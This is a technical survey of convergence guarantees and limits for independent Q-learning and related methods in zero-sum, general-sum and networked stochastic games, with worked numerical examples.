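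One obstacle is that each player keeps its own state values. Player 1 might value a state at 3 while player 2 values it at −2, a mismatch of 1 because the values should sum to zero. The perceived stage game is then not zero-sum, and the cancellation that made learning converge in repeated zero-sum games is no longer exact. Sayin and colleagues show that the mismatch disappears in the long run. In the simplest case, where both players' Q-values are accurate, the rewards in their targets cancel, so the targets sum to γ times the average sum of the players' values at the next state. With γ = 0.6, a mismatch of 1 in every state shrinks to 0.6, then 0.36, and so on. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, use the same shrinkage to measure how fast the mismatch disappears in a related algorithm.

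The separation between the timescales can be slight in practice. Sayin and colleagues' experiments used α = 1/n^0.9 and β = 1/n at the nth visit to a state, so β/α is 1/n^0.1. This ratio is still about a half after 1,000 visits, about a quarter after a million, and a tenth after 10 billion. The theorem requires the ratio to approach zero as visits increase, but that does not guarantee that the updates are well separated in a run of ordinary length.

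### What the convergence theorem covers

Sayin and colleagues prove convergence with probability 1 under two sets of assumptions. Both allow step sizes of the form α = 1/n^a and β = 1/n^b, where 0.5 < a < b ≤ 1.

| | Temperature kept above a floor | Temperature sent to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Connections between states | From any state, some sequence of actions can lead to any other | From any state, every sequence of actions can lead to any other |
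| Value estimates | End within a fixed multiple of the floor from the equilibrium values | Converge to the equilibrium values |
| Weighted-average strategies | Approach an approximate equilibrium | Approach equilibrium |

If the temperature has a floor, softmax gives every action some minimum probability, so the players keep trying every route between states. If the temperature falls to zero, the probabilities of some actions can vanish, so the game must be one where play reaches every state whatever the players do. The temperature must also fall very slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/log n, so that dividing by small probabilities does not produce huge corrections.

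The multiple in the first case is large. For the value estimates, it is at least (3 − γ)/(1 − γ)² times the natural logarithm of the number of joint actions. With three actions per player, this is 33 at a discount factor of 0.6 and 461 at 0.9. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the values at a discount factor of 0.9 lie between −10 and 10, so with a temperature floor above about 0.04, the error bound is wider than the whole range of possible values and guarantees nothing.

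The theorem covers the players' average strategies, not their current ones. The average strategy moves towards the current one by the fraction α at each visit, so recent play counts more than old play. Averages appear in the result because a local Q-value weights past payoffs in the same way and so tracks the payoff against the opponent's average strategy. The current strategies can be much less stable, since a low temperature magnifies small errors. At T = 0.01, if two actions are equally good, an error of 0.01 in the estimated difference between them raises the probability of playing one of them from 50 to 73 per cent.

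Decentralized Q-learning is also rational, unlike minimax-Q. If the opponent's strategy settles and keeps using every action, the player's value estimates converge to those of a best response, or close to them if the temperature is kept above a fixed minimum.

### The simulation

Sayin and colleagues tested the algorithm on games with 5 states, 3 actions per player and a discount factor of 0.6, with randomly generated rewards and transitions. Over 20 runs with a temperature floor of 0.0002, the value estimates ended within the guaranteed distance of the equilibrium values. When the temperature was instead scheduled to fall towards zero, the estimates approached the equilibrium values themselves. In both cases, the two players' estimates for each state eventually added up to nearly zero, and the spread between runs narrowed.

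The experiment supports the theorem less than it appears to, particularly when the temperature is supposed to fall to zero. In that case, the temperature starts at 0.07 and is still about 0.066 after a million visits to a state. By the paper's formula, halving it would take around 10⁹⁸ visits. The players were therefore learning at an almost constant temperature, and the good result suggests that softmax play distorted the values very little in this game.

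The rewards increase so steeply from one state to the next that those in the fifth state are typically thousands of times larger than those in the other four. In those four states, the stage-game payoffs therefore consist almost entirely of future value. This tests whether values spread correctly between states, but not the more usual case in which players must trade off immediate and future payoffs. The published plots show value estimates but not strategies.

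### Getting the strategies in use to converge

*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) extends the guarantee to the strategies the players actually use. Each player stores a strategy for every state and moves it in small steps towards an epsilon-greedy response to its Q-values. The player draws its actions from this stored strategy, so the gradual averaging that Sayin and colleagues needed for their analysis is now part of how the player acts. Q-values change fastest, strategies more slowly and state values slowest.

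The theorem implies that neither player can eventually gain more than 2x/(1 − γ)² times the largest expected reward by deviating, where x is the exploration rate and γ is the discount factor. With x = 0.01 and rewards of at most 1, this bound is 0.125 when γ = 0.6 but 2 when γ = 0.9. The algorithm also approaches equilibrium in games where any number of agents share the same reward.

This result requires a stronger assumption about the game, that it can move from any state to any other in a single step, whatever the players do. Donmez and colleagues only outline the proof for zero-sum games, because it closely follows earlier work, and they do not say how long convergence takes.

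### From a smoothed equilibrium to a Nash equilibrium

Chen and colleagues give limits on the amount of play needed. They measure distance from equilibrium by the Nash gap, which adds up the most each player could gain by deviating alone. A gap of zero means the players are at a Nash equilibrium.

Their algorithm for matrix games also stores a strategy. After each round, a player updates the Q-value of the action it took, using a step size α that is not divided by the action's probability. It then moves its strategy a fraction β of the way towards the softmax response to its Q-values. Because β is a fixed small fraction of α, the two updates differ in speed by a constant factor instead of an ever-growing one.

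At a fixed temperature, the players need on the order of 1/ε rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the QRE. The error here is the Nash gap with a bonus for randomness added to each player's payoff, which makes the gap zero at the QRE.

Getting close to a Nash equilibrium is much harder because it requires a low temperature. Each player at a QRE may gain up to T ln m by deviating, where m is the number of actions, so guaranteeing a Nash gap of 0.1 in a two-action game requires T below about 0.07.

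A low temperature can almost eliminate exploration. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the Q-values of two actions differ by at most 2, so softmax guarantees each action a probability of only

1 / (exp(2/T) + 1)

This floor is 12 per cent at T = 1 but about 2 in a billion at T = 0.1. At the lower floor, a player would try the neglected action about once every 500 million rounds. If the opponent changed strategy so that this action became the better one, the player could keep relying on an outdated Q-value for that long.

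Chen and colleagues' bound for softmax alone includes several powers of the inverse of this floor, so it grows exponentially as the target gap shrinks. For two actions and a target gap of 0.5, the expression in the bound exceeds 10³⁴. This is a worst-case upper limit, so it doesn't show that softmax learners are that slow. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, for example, both players keep trying both actions.

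### Where 1/ε⁸ comes from

Chen and colleagues remedy this with explicit exploration. They mix the softmax response with uniformly random play, which has weight T. If a player has two actions and T = 0.1, each action has a probability of at least 5 per cent. With this change, the players reach an expected Nash gap of ε in about 1/ε⁸ rounds, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

The exponent follows from four sources of error in the bound, each of which must shrink to about ε:

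- Softmax and uniform play add an error proportional to T, so T must be proportional to ε.
- Noise in the Q-values adds an error proportional to √α/T^1.5, so α must be proportional to ε⁵.
- Q-values lag behind the opponent's changing strategy, which adds an error proportional to β/(αT²), so β must be proportional to ε⁸.
- The effect of the starting point fades by the fraction β per round, so the players need about 1/β rounds, which is proportional to 1/ε⁸.

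By this count, halving the target gap takes 256 times as much play.

For Markov games, Chen and colleagues replace the slow value update with batches. During a batch, each player holds its state values fixed and learns the resulting stage games from a single continuous stretch of play. At the end of the batch, the player resets each v(s) to the average Q-value under its current strategy. Each reset is an approximate step of Shapley's method, so errors in the state values shrink by a factor of about γ per batch, and the number of batches needed grows only logarithmically as ε falls. The method again needs about 1/ε⁸ rounds in total if both players explore explicitly.

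This result assumes that, under any pair of deterministic strategies, play keeps reaching every state without settling into a fixed cycle. It bounds the expected gap at the end of a run, for step sizes chosen in advance to suit the target. The constants may be large because several terms in the bound contain 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

The first version of this work, *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives much lower figures of 1/ε rounds for matrix games and 1/ε² for Markov games, but only "up to a smoothing bias". These counts assume a fixed temperature and leave out the error that softmax play causes, so they measure the time to approach a smoothed equilibrium. The later paper added explicit exploration to obtain a polynomial count for Nash equilibrium.

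### A good opponent reveals little

Some of this slowness is unavoidable. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound for players who see only their own payoffs. They use a family of matrix games in which each player has two actions. Player 1 loses 1 with the probability shown below and otherwise loses nothing. Player 2 gains whatever player 1 loses. The number d is small and can be positive or negative.

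| Probability that player 1 loses | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays Top | 2/3 − d | 1/3 + d |
| Player 1 plays Bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Player 2's equilibrium strategy is to play Left half the time and Right half the time, whatever d is. Player 1's equilibrium strategy depends on d, so player 1 has to learn d. It should play Top about 59 per cent of the time if d is 0.05, but only about 43 per cent if d is −0.05. But when player 2 plays its equilibrium strategy, Top and Bottom each lose half the time for every d, so player 1's payoffs contain no information about d.

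If player 2 plays Left with probability 1/2 + δ instead, Top loses with probability

1/2 + δ/3 − 2δd

Only the last term depends on d, and it shrinks as player 2 approaches equilibrium. Detecting such a small difference in random outcomes takes on the order of 1/(δd)² rounds. Player 1 could estimate d to within about 1/√t after t rounds if δ stayed large, but δ must also shrink for the strategies in use to converge. If both players' errors shrink like 1/t^r, the total evidence about a d of that size is proportional to t × (1/t^(2r))², or t^(1 − 4r), which vanishes as t grows if r exceeds 1/4.

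Fiegel and colleagues conclude that no method can guarantee a root-mean-square Nash gap that shrinks faster than 1/t^(1/4) in all these games, or an average gap that shrinks faster than 1/t^(1/3). Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes at least about 1/ε⁴ rounds by the first measure and 1/ε³ by the second. If only the average of past strategies has to converge, about 1/ε² rounds are enough, because play in individual rounds can stay far from equilibrium and so remain informative. Players who could see each other's actions could also do better, by estimating the payoff matrix directly.

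The lower bound applies to players whose strategies must keep approaching equilibrium as play continues, so it does not strictly cover Chen and colleagues' algorithm, which is tuned to reach a chosen accuracy by the end of a run. Nobody has shown that such learners need 1/ε⁸ rounds, so a better analysis might reduce that figure.

### Faster methods that adjust strategies directly

The fastest known methods use mirror descent, which updates the strategy directly rather than through Q-values. After each round, the player estimates the loss from the action it took, dividing the observed loss by the action's probability so that the estimate is correct on average. It then shifts probability away from actions with high estimated losses, while limiting how far the strategy can move. A regulariser, an added penalty on extreme strategies, stabilises learning and weakens over time.

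In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2023) give methods for players who learn only from their own payoffs. After t rounds, the current strategies' gap from equilibrium is about 1/t^(1/8) in matrix games and slightly worse than 1/t^(1/9) in Markov games. They knew of no earlier rate for current strategies in this setting. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, achieve the best possible rate for matrix games, 1/t^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. They use a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, which prevents the loss estimates from destabilising the strategy. With high probability, their guarantee holds at every round simultaneously.

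*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) obtains the same rate in Markov games, reducing the number of rounds needed from slightly more than 1/ε⁹ to about 1/ε⁴. Since Markov games include matrix games, the lower bound for matrix games applies here too, so no method can improve the exponent.

Zhang's method also has to keep the stage games nearly fixed. Each player uses one set of state values to define the stage games and a second, faster-moving set to average the samples. The values that define the games change only after play has visited every state at least once, and then only by a small, capped amount. The regulariser weakens more slowly when those values lag behind the samples. Sayin and colleagues' algorithm uses a single estimate, v(s), which has to both average out noise and change slowly enough to keep the stage games nearly fixed.

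In Zhang's method, both players always have identical estimates of the state values. Their payoffs are exact opposites, so each can work out the other's reward from its own, and they start from the same initial values and see the same states. This requires both players to know that the game is zero-sum and to run the same algorithm, whereas decentralized Q-learning requires no knowledge of the game's structure. If only one player runs Zhang's method, it still learns to earn the best-response value against any opponent whose strategy settles.

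The guarantee assumes a limit on the expected time to get from any state to any other, whatever strategies the players use. For a given gap, the bound on the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)⁹, where γ is the discount factor, so raising γ from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies the bound by about 260,000.

Convergence speed depends on what players know as well as on the algorithm. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) studies players who know all rewards and transition probabilities and can see one another's strategies. In games of fixed length, they need only about 1/ε updates, even in certain zero-sum networks of three or more players. They calculate these updates from what they know rather than learning by trial and error. The zero-sum structure also matters. Yorulmaz and colleagues show that, under a complexity assumption,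 no polynomial-time guarantee of this kind is possible for independent learners in general-sum discounted games.

### Which of these methods are still Q-learning?

The table lists the guarantees for players who see only the state and their own actions and payoffs. The counts leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Games | What approaches equilibrium | Rounds for a gap of ε | How it chooses actions |
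|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sayin and colleagues | Markov | Value estimates and weighted-average strategies | No rate | Softmax on Q-values |
| Donmez and colleagues | Markov | Strategies in use, up to an exploration error | No rate | Stored strategy that follows Q-values |
| Chen and colleagues, with explicit exploration | Matrix and Markov | Strategies at the end of a run, on average | 1/ε⁸ | Stored strategy that follows Q-values |
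| Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | Matrix | Strategies in use at every round | 1/ε⁴ | Mirror descent |
| Zhang | Markov | Strategies in use at every round | 1/ε⁴ | Mirror descent, with learned state values |

Decentralized Q-learning is the only method in the table in which the Q-values alone determine the action probabilities at a given temperature. The algorithms of Donmez and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also learn a Q-value for each action, but as actor-critic methods they keep the strategy (the actor) separate from the values that guide it (the critic). The mirror-descent methods store no action values, so their faster rates do not apply to Q-learners.

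The difference in exponents matters a great deal at high accuracy. For a gap of ε = 0.01, 1/ε⁴ is 100 million and 1/ε⁸ is 10¹⁶. Ignoring constant factors, at a million rounds per second the first would take under two minutes and the second more than 300 years.

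## What happens when the game is not zero-sum or has many players?

Softmax learners settle in zero-sum games at any positive temperature because the players' payoffs cancel in the convergence proof. In other games the payoffs need not cancel, and learners may cycle or behave chaotically. Enough exploration still makes softmax learners settle in any game, but the required temperature can be so high that they play almost at random. Epsilon-greedy learners settle in some two-player, two-action games but not in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, epsilon-greedy learners that never settle can earn far more than they would at equilibrium. Agents that hold their policies fixed for long batches can reach equilibrium with little exploration, but only in games where players can get there by improving their policies one player at a time.

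### Epsilon-greedy learners in two-by-two games

*Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning with ǫ-greedy Exploration* (Gomes and Kowalczyk, 2009) models two epsilon-greedy agents in repeated two-action matrix games. Each agent plays its lower-valued action with probability ε/2. The average payoff that a Q-value tracks stays constant until the opponent's two Q-values cross, then jumps.

In one experiment, two agents played a prisoner's dilemma with ε = 0.4, one initially favouring defection and the other cooperation. After about 20 rounds the cooperator switched, and both agents settled on defection. In a second game, which has no deterministic equilibrium, individual runs kept cycling. The median Q-values over 5,000 runs still levelled off as if the agents had settled, because the runs were at different points of the cycle.

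In *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) used a similar model with infinitely small steps to classify all two-player, two-action games. They found that the outcome depends on the game's equilibria and on whether some pair of actions gives both players higher payoffs than equilibrium does. If a game has two deterministic equilibria, the comparison uses each player's less preferred one.

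| Equilibria | Can both players do better than at equilibrium? | Example | Do the learners settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, in mixed strategies | No | Matching pennies | Yes, at the mixed equilibrium |
| One, in mixed strategies | Yes | Spoiled child | Never |
| Two deterministic, one mixed | No | Film game | Yes, at a deterministic equilibrium |
| Two deterministic, one mixed | Yes | Chicken | Depends on the starting values |
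| One deterministic, with a dominant action | No | Deadlock | Yes, at the equilibrium |
| One deterministic, with a dominant action | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma | Depends on the starting values |

A dominant action is one that is better whatever the other player does.

The result for matching pennies is compatible with the endless cycling of greedy learners because Wunder and colleagues use a weaker definition of settling. Each player's greedy action keeps switching, but the share of time the player spends on each action within a short period approaches one half. The cycles shrink because exploration brings each player's two Q-values slightly closer together on every loop. Gomes and Kowalczyk's second game belongs to the same class, yet their learners were still cycling after 400 rounds with a step size of 0.1. Convergence in the limit of tiny steps may therefore not be visible in an ordinary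 run.

In the spoiled child game, a parent chooses whether to spoil or punish a child, who chooses whether to behave or misbehave. Spoiling a well-behaved child gives the parent a payoff of 1 and the child a payoff of 2, compared with 2/3 and 1.5 at equilibrium. When the learners happen to reach this outcome, the values of spoiling and behaving rise, which keeps the learners there for a while. The child then learns through exploration that misbehaving gives it a payoff of 3. It starts to misbehave, the parent switches to punishing, and the cycle starts again.

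### Why defectors drift back to cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma used by Wunder and colleagues, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other player does, so one might expect any learner to learn to defect.

Suppose ε is 0.1, the discount factor is 0, both players are defecting, and all their Q-values are 2. Defecting pays 1.15 on average, and each player updates the Q-value for defecting in 95 per cent of rounds, so that value falls quickly. Cooperating would pay only 0.15 on average, but each player tries it in 5 per cent of rounds, so the Q-value for cooperating falls almost nine times more slowly. Cooperating soon has the higher Q-value, and the player switches to it.

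Once both players cooperate, the estimated value of cooperating approaches 2.85. Defecting would yield 3.85, but its estimated value rises slowly because the players rarely try it. If the estimate for defecting starts at 2, it takes about 12 time units (of 1/α rounds each) to overtake the estimate for cooperating. With ε = 0.01, it takes about 137 units. Less exploration makes cooperation last longer. Wunder and colleagues conclude that when play does not converge to mutual defection, it approaches constant cooperation as ε goes to zero.

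Mutual defection becomes permanent only if the Q-values fall below about 1.2, where defection's value is so close to 1.15 that it falls more slowly than cooperation's. Low starting values lead to this outcome, which is consistent with Gomes and Kowalczyk's run, where the Q-values began at 0 and 1. From higher starting values, Wunder and colleagues' learners moved chaotically between cooperation and defection and earned about 2.75 and 2.45 on average. In the same game, learners using the idealised WoLF rule converged to mutual defection and earned 1 each. In chicken, learners that kept cycling averaged at least 5.7, compared with 3.3 at the mixed equilibrium.

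These learners have no memory of earlier rounds, so they cannot reward cooperation or punish defection. They cooperate because their estimate of the value of defecting is out of date. Wunder and colleagues only sketch their proofs, and the classification covers games with a single state. Their simulations used a step size of 0.0001, and they note that larger steps give the same patterns with more noise.

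### How much exploration is enough?

Softmax learners at low temperatures can also fail to converge in general-sum games, and more players make this more likely. According to *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), Sanders and colleagues reported in 2018 that learning with little exploration failed to converge with as few as five agents, and that non-convergence became the norm as the number of players grew.

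A high enough temperature prevents it. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, proved that the Q-learning dynamics converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in any game with N players if every player's temperature satisfies

T > δ (N − 1)

Here δ is the influence bound, the most that one player can change another's payoff by switching actions while the other's action stays fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who switches from cooperation to defection lowers the other player's payoff by 3 whatever the other does, so δ is 3 and any temperature above 3 is enough.

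The payoff terms in the zero-sum proof's formula for dD/dt no longer cancel and can increase D, the divergence from the QRE. The size of the payoffs limits this increase, so at a high enough temperature the entropy terms outweigh it. The bound grows with N because each additional player can add to the payoff terms of all the others.

### Networks in which each agent has few neighbours

In many systems, an agent's payoff depends on only a few others. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) studied network games like those of Leonardos and colleagues, but did not require them to be zero-sum. It replaced the total number of players in the bound with the number of neighbours.

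One can derive such a bound from the formula for D. Let d_k be the ordinary straight-line distance between agent k's strategy x_k and its QRE strategy p_k. If A_kl is k's payoff matrix against neighbour l, the payoff terms for this pair add up to

(x_k − p_k) · [A_kl + A_lkᵀ] (x_l − p_l) ≤ σ d_k d_l ≤ σ (d_k² + d_l²) / 2

The symbol ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns, so that the bracket adds the two players' payoffs for each pair of actions. The number σ is the largest factor by which any such sum can stretch a vector. If every pair plays a zero-sum game, σ is 0. An agent with n neighbours therefore contributes at most σnd_k²/2 to the increase in D, while its entropy term reduces D by at least T_k d_k². D must fall if

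T_k > σ n / 2

for every agent. Hussain and colleagues state the condition with n as the largest number of neighbours that any agent has.

One of their test games has three actions, and fictitious play fails to converge in it with two players. The game has σ = 2 and, in the version used here, δ = 1.2. The table shows the temperatures above which each theorem guarantees convergence.

| Network | Most neighbours | Bound for any game, δ(N − 1) | Network bound, σn/2 |
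|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 5 agents | 2 | 4.8 | 2 |
| Ring of 15 agents | 2 | 16.8 | 2 |
| 5 agents, all connected | 4 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 15 agents, all connected | 14 | 16.8 | 14 |

Adding agents to the ring doesn't change the network bound. The simulations showed the same pattern, with the lowest temperature at which play settled staying about the same in rings of different sizes but rising roughly in proportion to the number of agents when all were connected. The bound also depends strongly on how far the game is from zero-sum. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a tie gives one player 0.01 and the other −0.05, σ is only 0.04, so any temperature above 0.04 is enough for play to settle on a ring.

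These results concern the differential equation for learning, and the simulated agents updated every action's value in every round. Independent learners may need the adjusted step sizes of Leslie and Collins, or long batches, to follow the equation's path.

### Random networks

Counting the best-connected agent's neighbours can overestimate how much exploration a network needs. Hussain and colleagues show that if every pair plays the same game, the network's spectral radius can replace this count. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of the table showing which agents are connected, and it never exceeds the largest number of neighbours. In a star of five agents, the hub has four neighbours but the spectral radius is 2.

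Leonte and colleagues used this measure to study networks in which each pair of agents is connected with probability p. They proved that with probability at least 1 − e, the spectral radius is at most

(N − 1)p + √( 2(N − 1)p(1 − p) ln(2N/e) ) + (2/3) ln(2N/e)

The first term is the expected number of neighbours, and the other two allow for chance variation. With an average of 10 neighbours per agent, the formula gives about 29 for 200 agents and about 32 for 2,000, at 95 per cent confidence. If every agent were connected to every other, the spectral radius would rise from 199 to 1,999. Multiplying these figures by a payoff factor such as σ gives the temperature that guarantees convergence.

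In simulations of a rock-paper-scissors variant with p = 0.05, temperatures below 2 were enough for convergence even with more than 150 agents. With p = 0.75, play could fail to converge with as few as 25 agents. Leonte and colleagues saw a similar pattern in networks where different pairs play different games, a case their theorem does not cover. They also simulated 200 agents in five communities and found that communities with fewer internal connections tended to settle at lower temperatures.

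### Games that are nearly zero-sum

If the temperature is too low for these guarantees, play may never settle, but it can still stay close to a known point. In *Beyond Strict Competition*, Hussain and colleagues compare a game with a nearby zero-sum network game. The distance between the two games, written δ in this result, is the largest difference between them in what any player gains by changing strategy. If p is the QRE of the zero-sum game, then in the long run

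D(p ‖ x) ≤ N δ / T_min

where T_min is the lowest temperature.

For example, suppose player 1 in matching pennies wins 1.1 instead of 1 when both show Heads, while player 2 still loses 1. The distance from ordinary matching pennies is 0.1. At T = 1 the bound is 0.2, which allows either player's probability of Heads to be between about 21 and 79 per cent. If player 1 wins 1.01 instead, the range narrows to between 40 and 60 per cent. But with that same payoff at T = 0.1, the range is again 21 to 79 per cent, because the bound depends on the ratio of distance to temperature.

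The theorem locates play approximately whether play converges, cycles or is chaotic, but it does not determine which of these will happen. In this example, the network condition shows when play converges. With the extra prize of 0.1, σ is also 0.1, and play converges at any temperature above 0.05.

### The cost of stability

As in zero-sum games, raising the temperature usually moves the resting point away from Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the general theorem guarantees convergence for temperatures above 3. At T = 3, each softmax player cooperates about 42 per cent of the time, even though defecting always yields a payoff 1 higher. Each could therefore gain about 0.42 per round by always defecting.

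The guarantee is also far stricter than this game requires. Because the advantage of defecting never changes, the Q-learning dynamics settle at any positive temperature. At T = 0.5, each player cooperates only 12 per cent of the time. In the three-action network game, by contrast, the temperature does not affect how close play comes to Nash, because playing each action one third of the time is both a QRE and a Nash equilibrium at every temperature. Exploration therefore stabilises play without changing where it settles.

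Hussain and colleagues tested how exploration affects payoffs in 35 randomly generated games with five or seven players. On average, the players' total payoff fell as the temperature rose, though not in every game. The prisoner's dilemma is an exception, because exploration leads the players to cooperate by accident. At T = 3, each player earns about 1.83 on average, compared with 1 at the Nash equilibrium.

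They also proved that play that does not settle can be at least as good for the group as equilibrium. Suppose the agents in a network game have no regret and their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Each agent then earns at least as much as its average strategy would have earned against the others' actual play. In a network game, that amount depends only on the others' average strategies, so in the long run the agents' total payoff is at least the equilibrium total, though an individual agent may still earn less than at equilibrium.

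Hussain and colleagues (2024) propose a way to reduce exploration without losing stability. A coordinator starts with temperatures high enough to guarantee convergence, then repeatedly lowers the temperature of whichever agent could gain most by deviating. When play no longer settles, the coordinator returns to the last stable point. On 500 random ring networks of 15 agents, the method generally brought play closer to Nash equilibrium. The learners still act independently, but the coordinator must monitor all their strategies and set their temperatures.

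### Fixing policies for long batches

Gürdal Arslan and Serdar Yüksel took a different approach in 2017. Their algorithm shares the name decentralized Q-learning with Sayin and colleagues' later method but works differently. Time is divided into long batches, and all agents revise their policies only between batches. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, describe the procedure, which has four steps for each agent:

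1. Throughout the batch, the agent follows a deterministic baseline policy, except that it takes a random action with a small fixed probability.
2. It runs ordinary Q-learning on its own actions and payoffs.
3. At the end of the batch, it keeps its baseline policy if the Q-values show that policy to be optimal within a small tolerance.
4. Otherwise, it still keeps the policy with some probability, called inertia. If it does not, it switches to a policy drawn at random from those that its Q-values show to be optimal within the tolerance.

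The other agents' behaviour is fixed during a batch, so the single-agent theory applies, and a long enough batch makes the Q-values as accurate as needed with high probability.

Inertia prevents agents from repeatedly switching past each other. If the two friends in the film game go to different films, each one's best reply is to go to the other's film, but if both switch, they miss each other again. With an inertia of one half, exactly one of them switches with a 50 per cent chance after each batch, and then they meet.

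### When does this reach equilibrium?

The guarantee covers weakly acyclic games. A game is weakly acyclic if it has a deterministic equilibrium and if, from any combination of deterministic policies, at least one sequence of single-player switches to a best reply leads to such an equilibrium. Other sequences may cycle. The film game qualifies because one switch leads to an equilibrium whenever the friends are apart. The prisoner's dilemma qualifies too, because each cooperator can switch to defection in turn. Games in which all agents share the same reward are another important case.

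Matching pennies fails both parts of the definition. It has no deterministic equilibrium, and at every outcome only the loser can switch to a best reply. Every chain of these switches therefore cycles endlessly through the same four outcomes as the greedy learners did. Longer batches would give the players more accurate values but would not help them settle, because even with accurate values, the loser gains by switching.

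Batching changes the outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. Epsilon-greedy learners that can switch actions after every update may keep returning to cooperation because one of their Q-values is out of date. Batch learners wait until both Q-values are accurate before deciding whether to switch, so with high probability they end up at mutual defection from any starting point.

The proof for weakly acyclic games compares the chance of entering equilibrium with the chance of leaving it. From any non-equilibrium policies, the agents have at least a fixed positive chance of reaching equilibrium within a certain number of batches. Once at equilibrium, they leave only if a learning error makes a policy look worse than it is, and longer batches make such errors rarer. If the agents entered with probability 0.1 per batch and left with probability 0.001, they would spend about 99 per cent of batches at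 equilibrium in the long run.

In the original method, each agent learns the best policy for an agent that never explores, and its exploration disturbs the other agents' estimates, so the exploration rate must be small. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* removes this restriction. Its agents learn the value of their policies including exploration. For any fixed exploration rate between 0 and 1, they converge to an equilibrium among epsilon-greedy policies if the game is weakly acyclic and the batches are long enough. They also revise their values gradually between batches, and this can affect which equilibrium they reach.

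### Agents that revise at different times

Arslan and Yüksel's method requires all agents to agree on when batches end. Yongacoglu and colleagues drop this requirement, so one agent may change its policy in the middle of another's batch. The second agent's batch then mixes data from before and after the change, and the second agent must discard the older data quickly.

Shrinking step sizes make Q-values slow to adapt when an opponent changes policy. With a step size of 1/n, the Q-value for an immediate payoff is a simple average of all past samples. If an opponent changes policy after 10,000 samples, the old data still have half the weight after another 10,000, and it takes 990,000 new samples to reduce their weight to 1 per cent. With a constant step size of 0.01, about 460 samples are enough. Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore use constant step sizes, which leave some permanent noise in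 the Q-values but let the estimates recover after a policy change. Inertia also helps by creating periods when no player changes policy, so that everyone's estimates can catch up.

They prove that in weakly acyclic games, the agents' baseline policies form an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired at every sufficiently late time. The result requires small step sizes and exploration rates. The shortest batch must be long enough for those step sizes, and no batch may be longer than a fixed multiple of the shortest. Every state must also be reachable from every other state through some sequence of joint actions.

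These requirements are hard to check in practice. The theorem shows that suitable step sizes and batch lengths exist but gives no formula for them. The tolerance in the third step must also be smaller than the smallest non-zero difference between two optimal Q-values in the same state, across all deterministic policies the other agents might use. An agent that sees only its own payoffs cannot know this difference in advance.

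## What can no independent learner be guaranteed to achieve?

Independent learners have guarantees only in particular classes of games, such as zero-sum or weakly acyclic ones, and several results explain why. If players ignore each other's payoffs, no smooth deterministic learning rule reaches Nash equilibrium in every game. In some Markov games, even correct Q-values do not determine the equilibrium strategies. In general-sum Markov games, under standard assumptions about computation, independent learners cannot reach even a much weaker equilibrium in a reasonable time. Most of these limits do not apply to two-player zero-sum games.

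### Learning rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) calls a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs, though they may depend on the player's own payoffs and everyone's current strategies. An independent learner has less information than this, so any limit on what uncoupled rules can achieve also applies to it.

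The theorem concerns rules written as smooth differential equations, like the Q-learning dynamics. No uncoupled rule of this kind converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Convergence here means that small deviations from equilibrium shrink exponentially.

One proof uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players each show Heads or Tails. Each earns 1 for differing from the next player and 0 for matching, with player 1 coming after player 3. In the only equilibrium, every player shows Heads half the time.

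Suppose an uncoupled rule converges in this game and in all similar games. If player 3's prize for showing Heads against Tails rises from 1 to 1.5, player 3 is willing to mix only if player 1 shows Heads 60 per cent of the time. The new equilibrium therefore has player 1 at 60 per cent and the others still at 50, and the rule must leave player 1 at rest there. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so the rule must also leave player 1 at rest at 60 per cent in the original game when the others are at 50. The same argument works for any probability near one half, so in the original game the rule does not return player 1 to 50 per cent after a small deviation while the others stay there.

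The same is true of players 2 and 3. In the matrix of derivatives that describes motion near the equilibrium, the diagonal entries give each player's response to its own deviation, and all three are zero. The matrix's eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, so they also sum to zero. Their real parts are the rates at which small deviations grow or shrink. Play can converge exponentially only if all the real parts are negative, which is impossible when they sum to zero.

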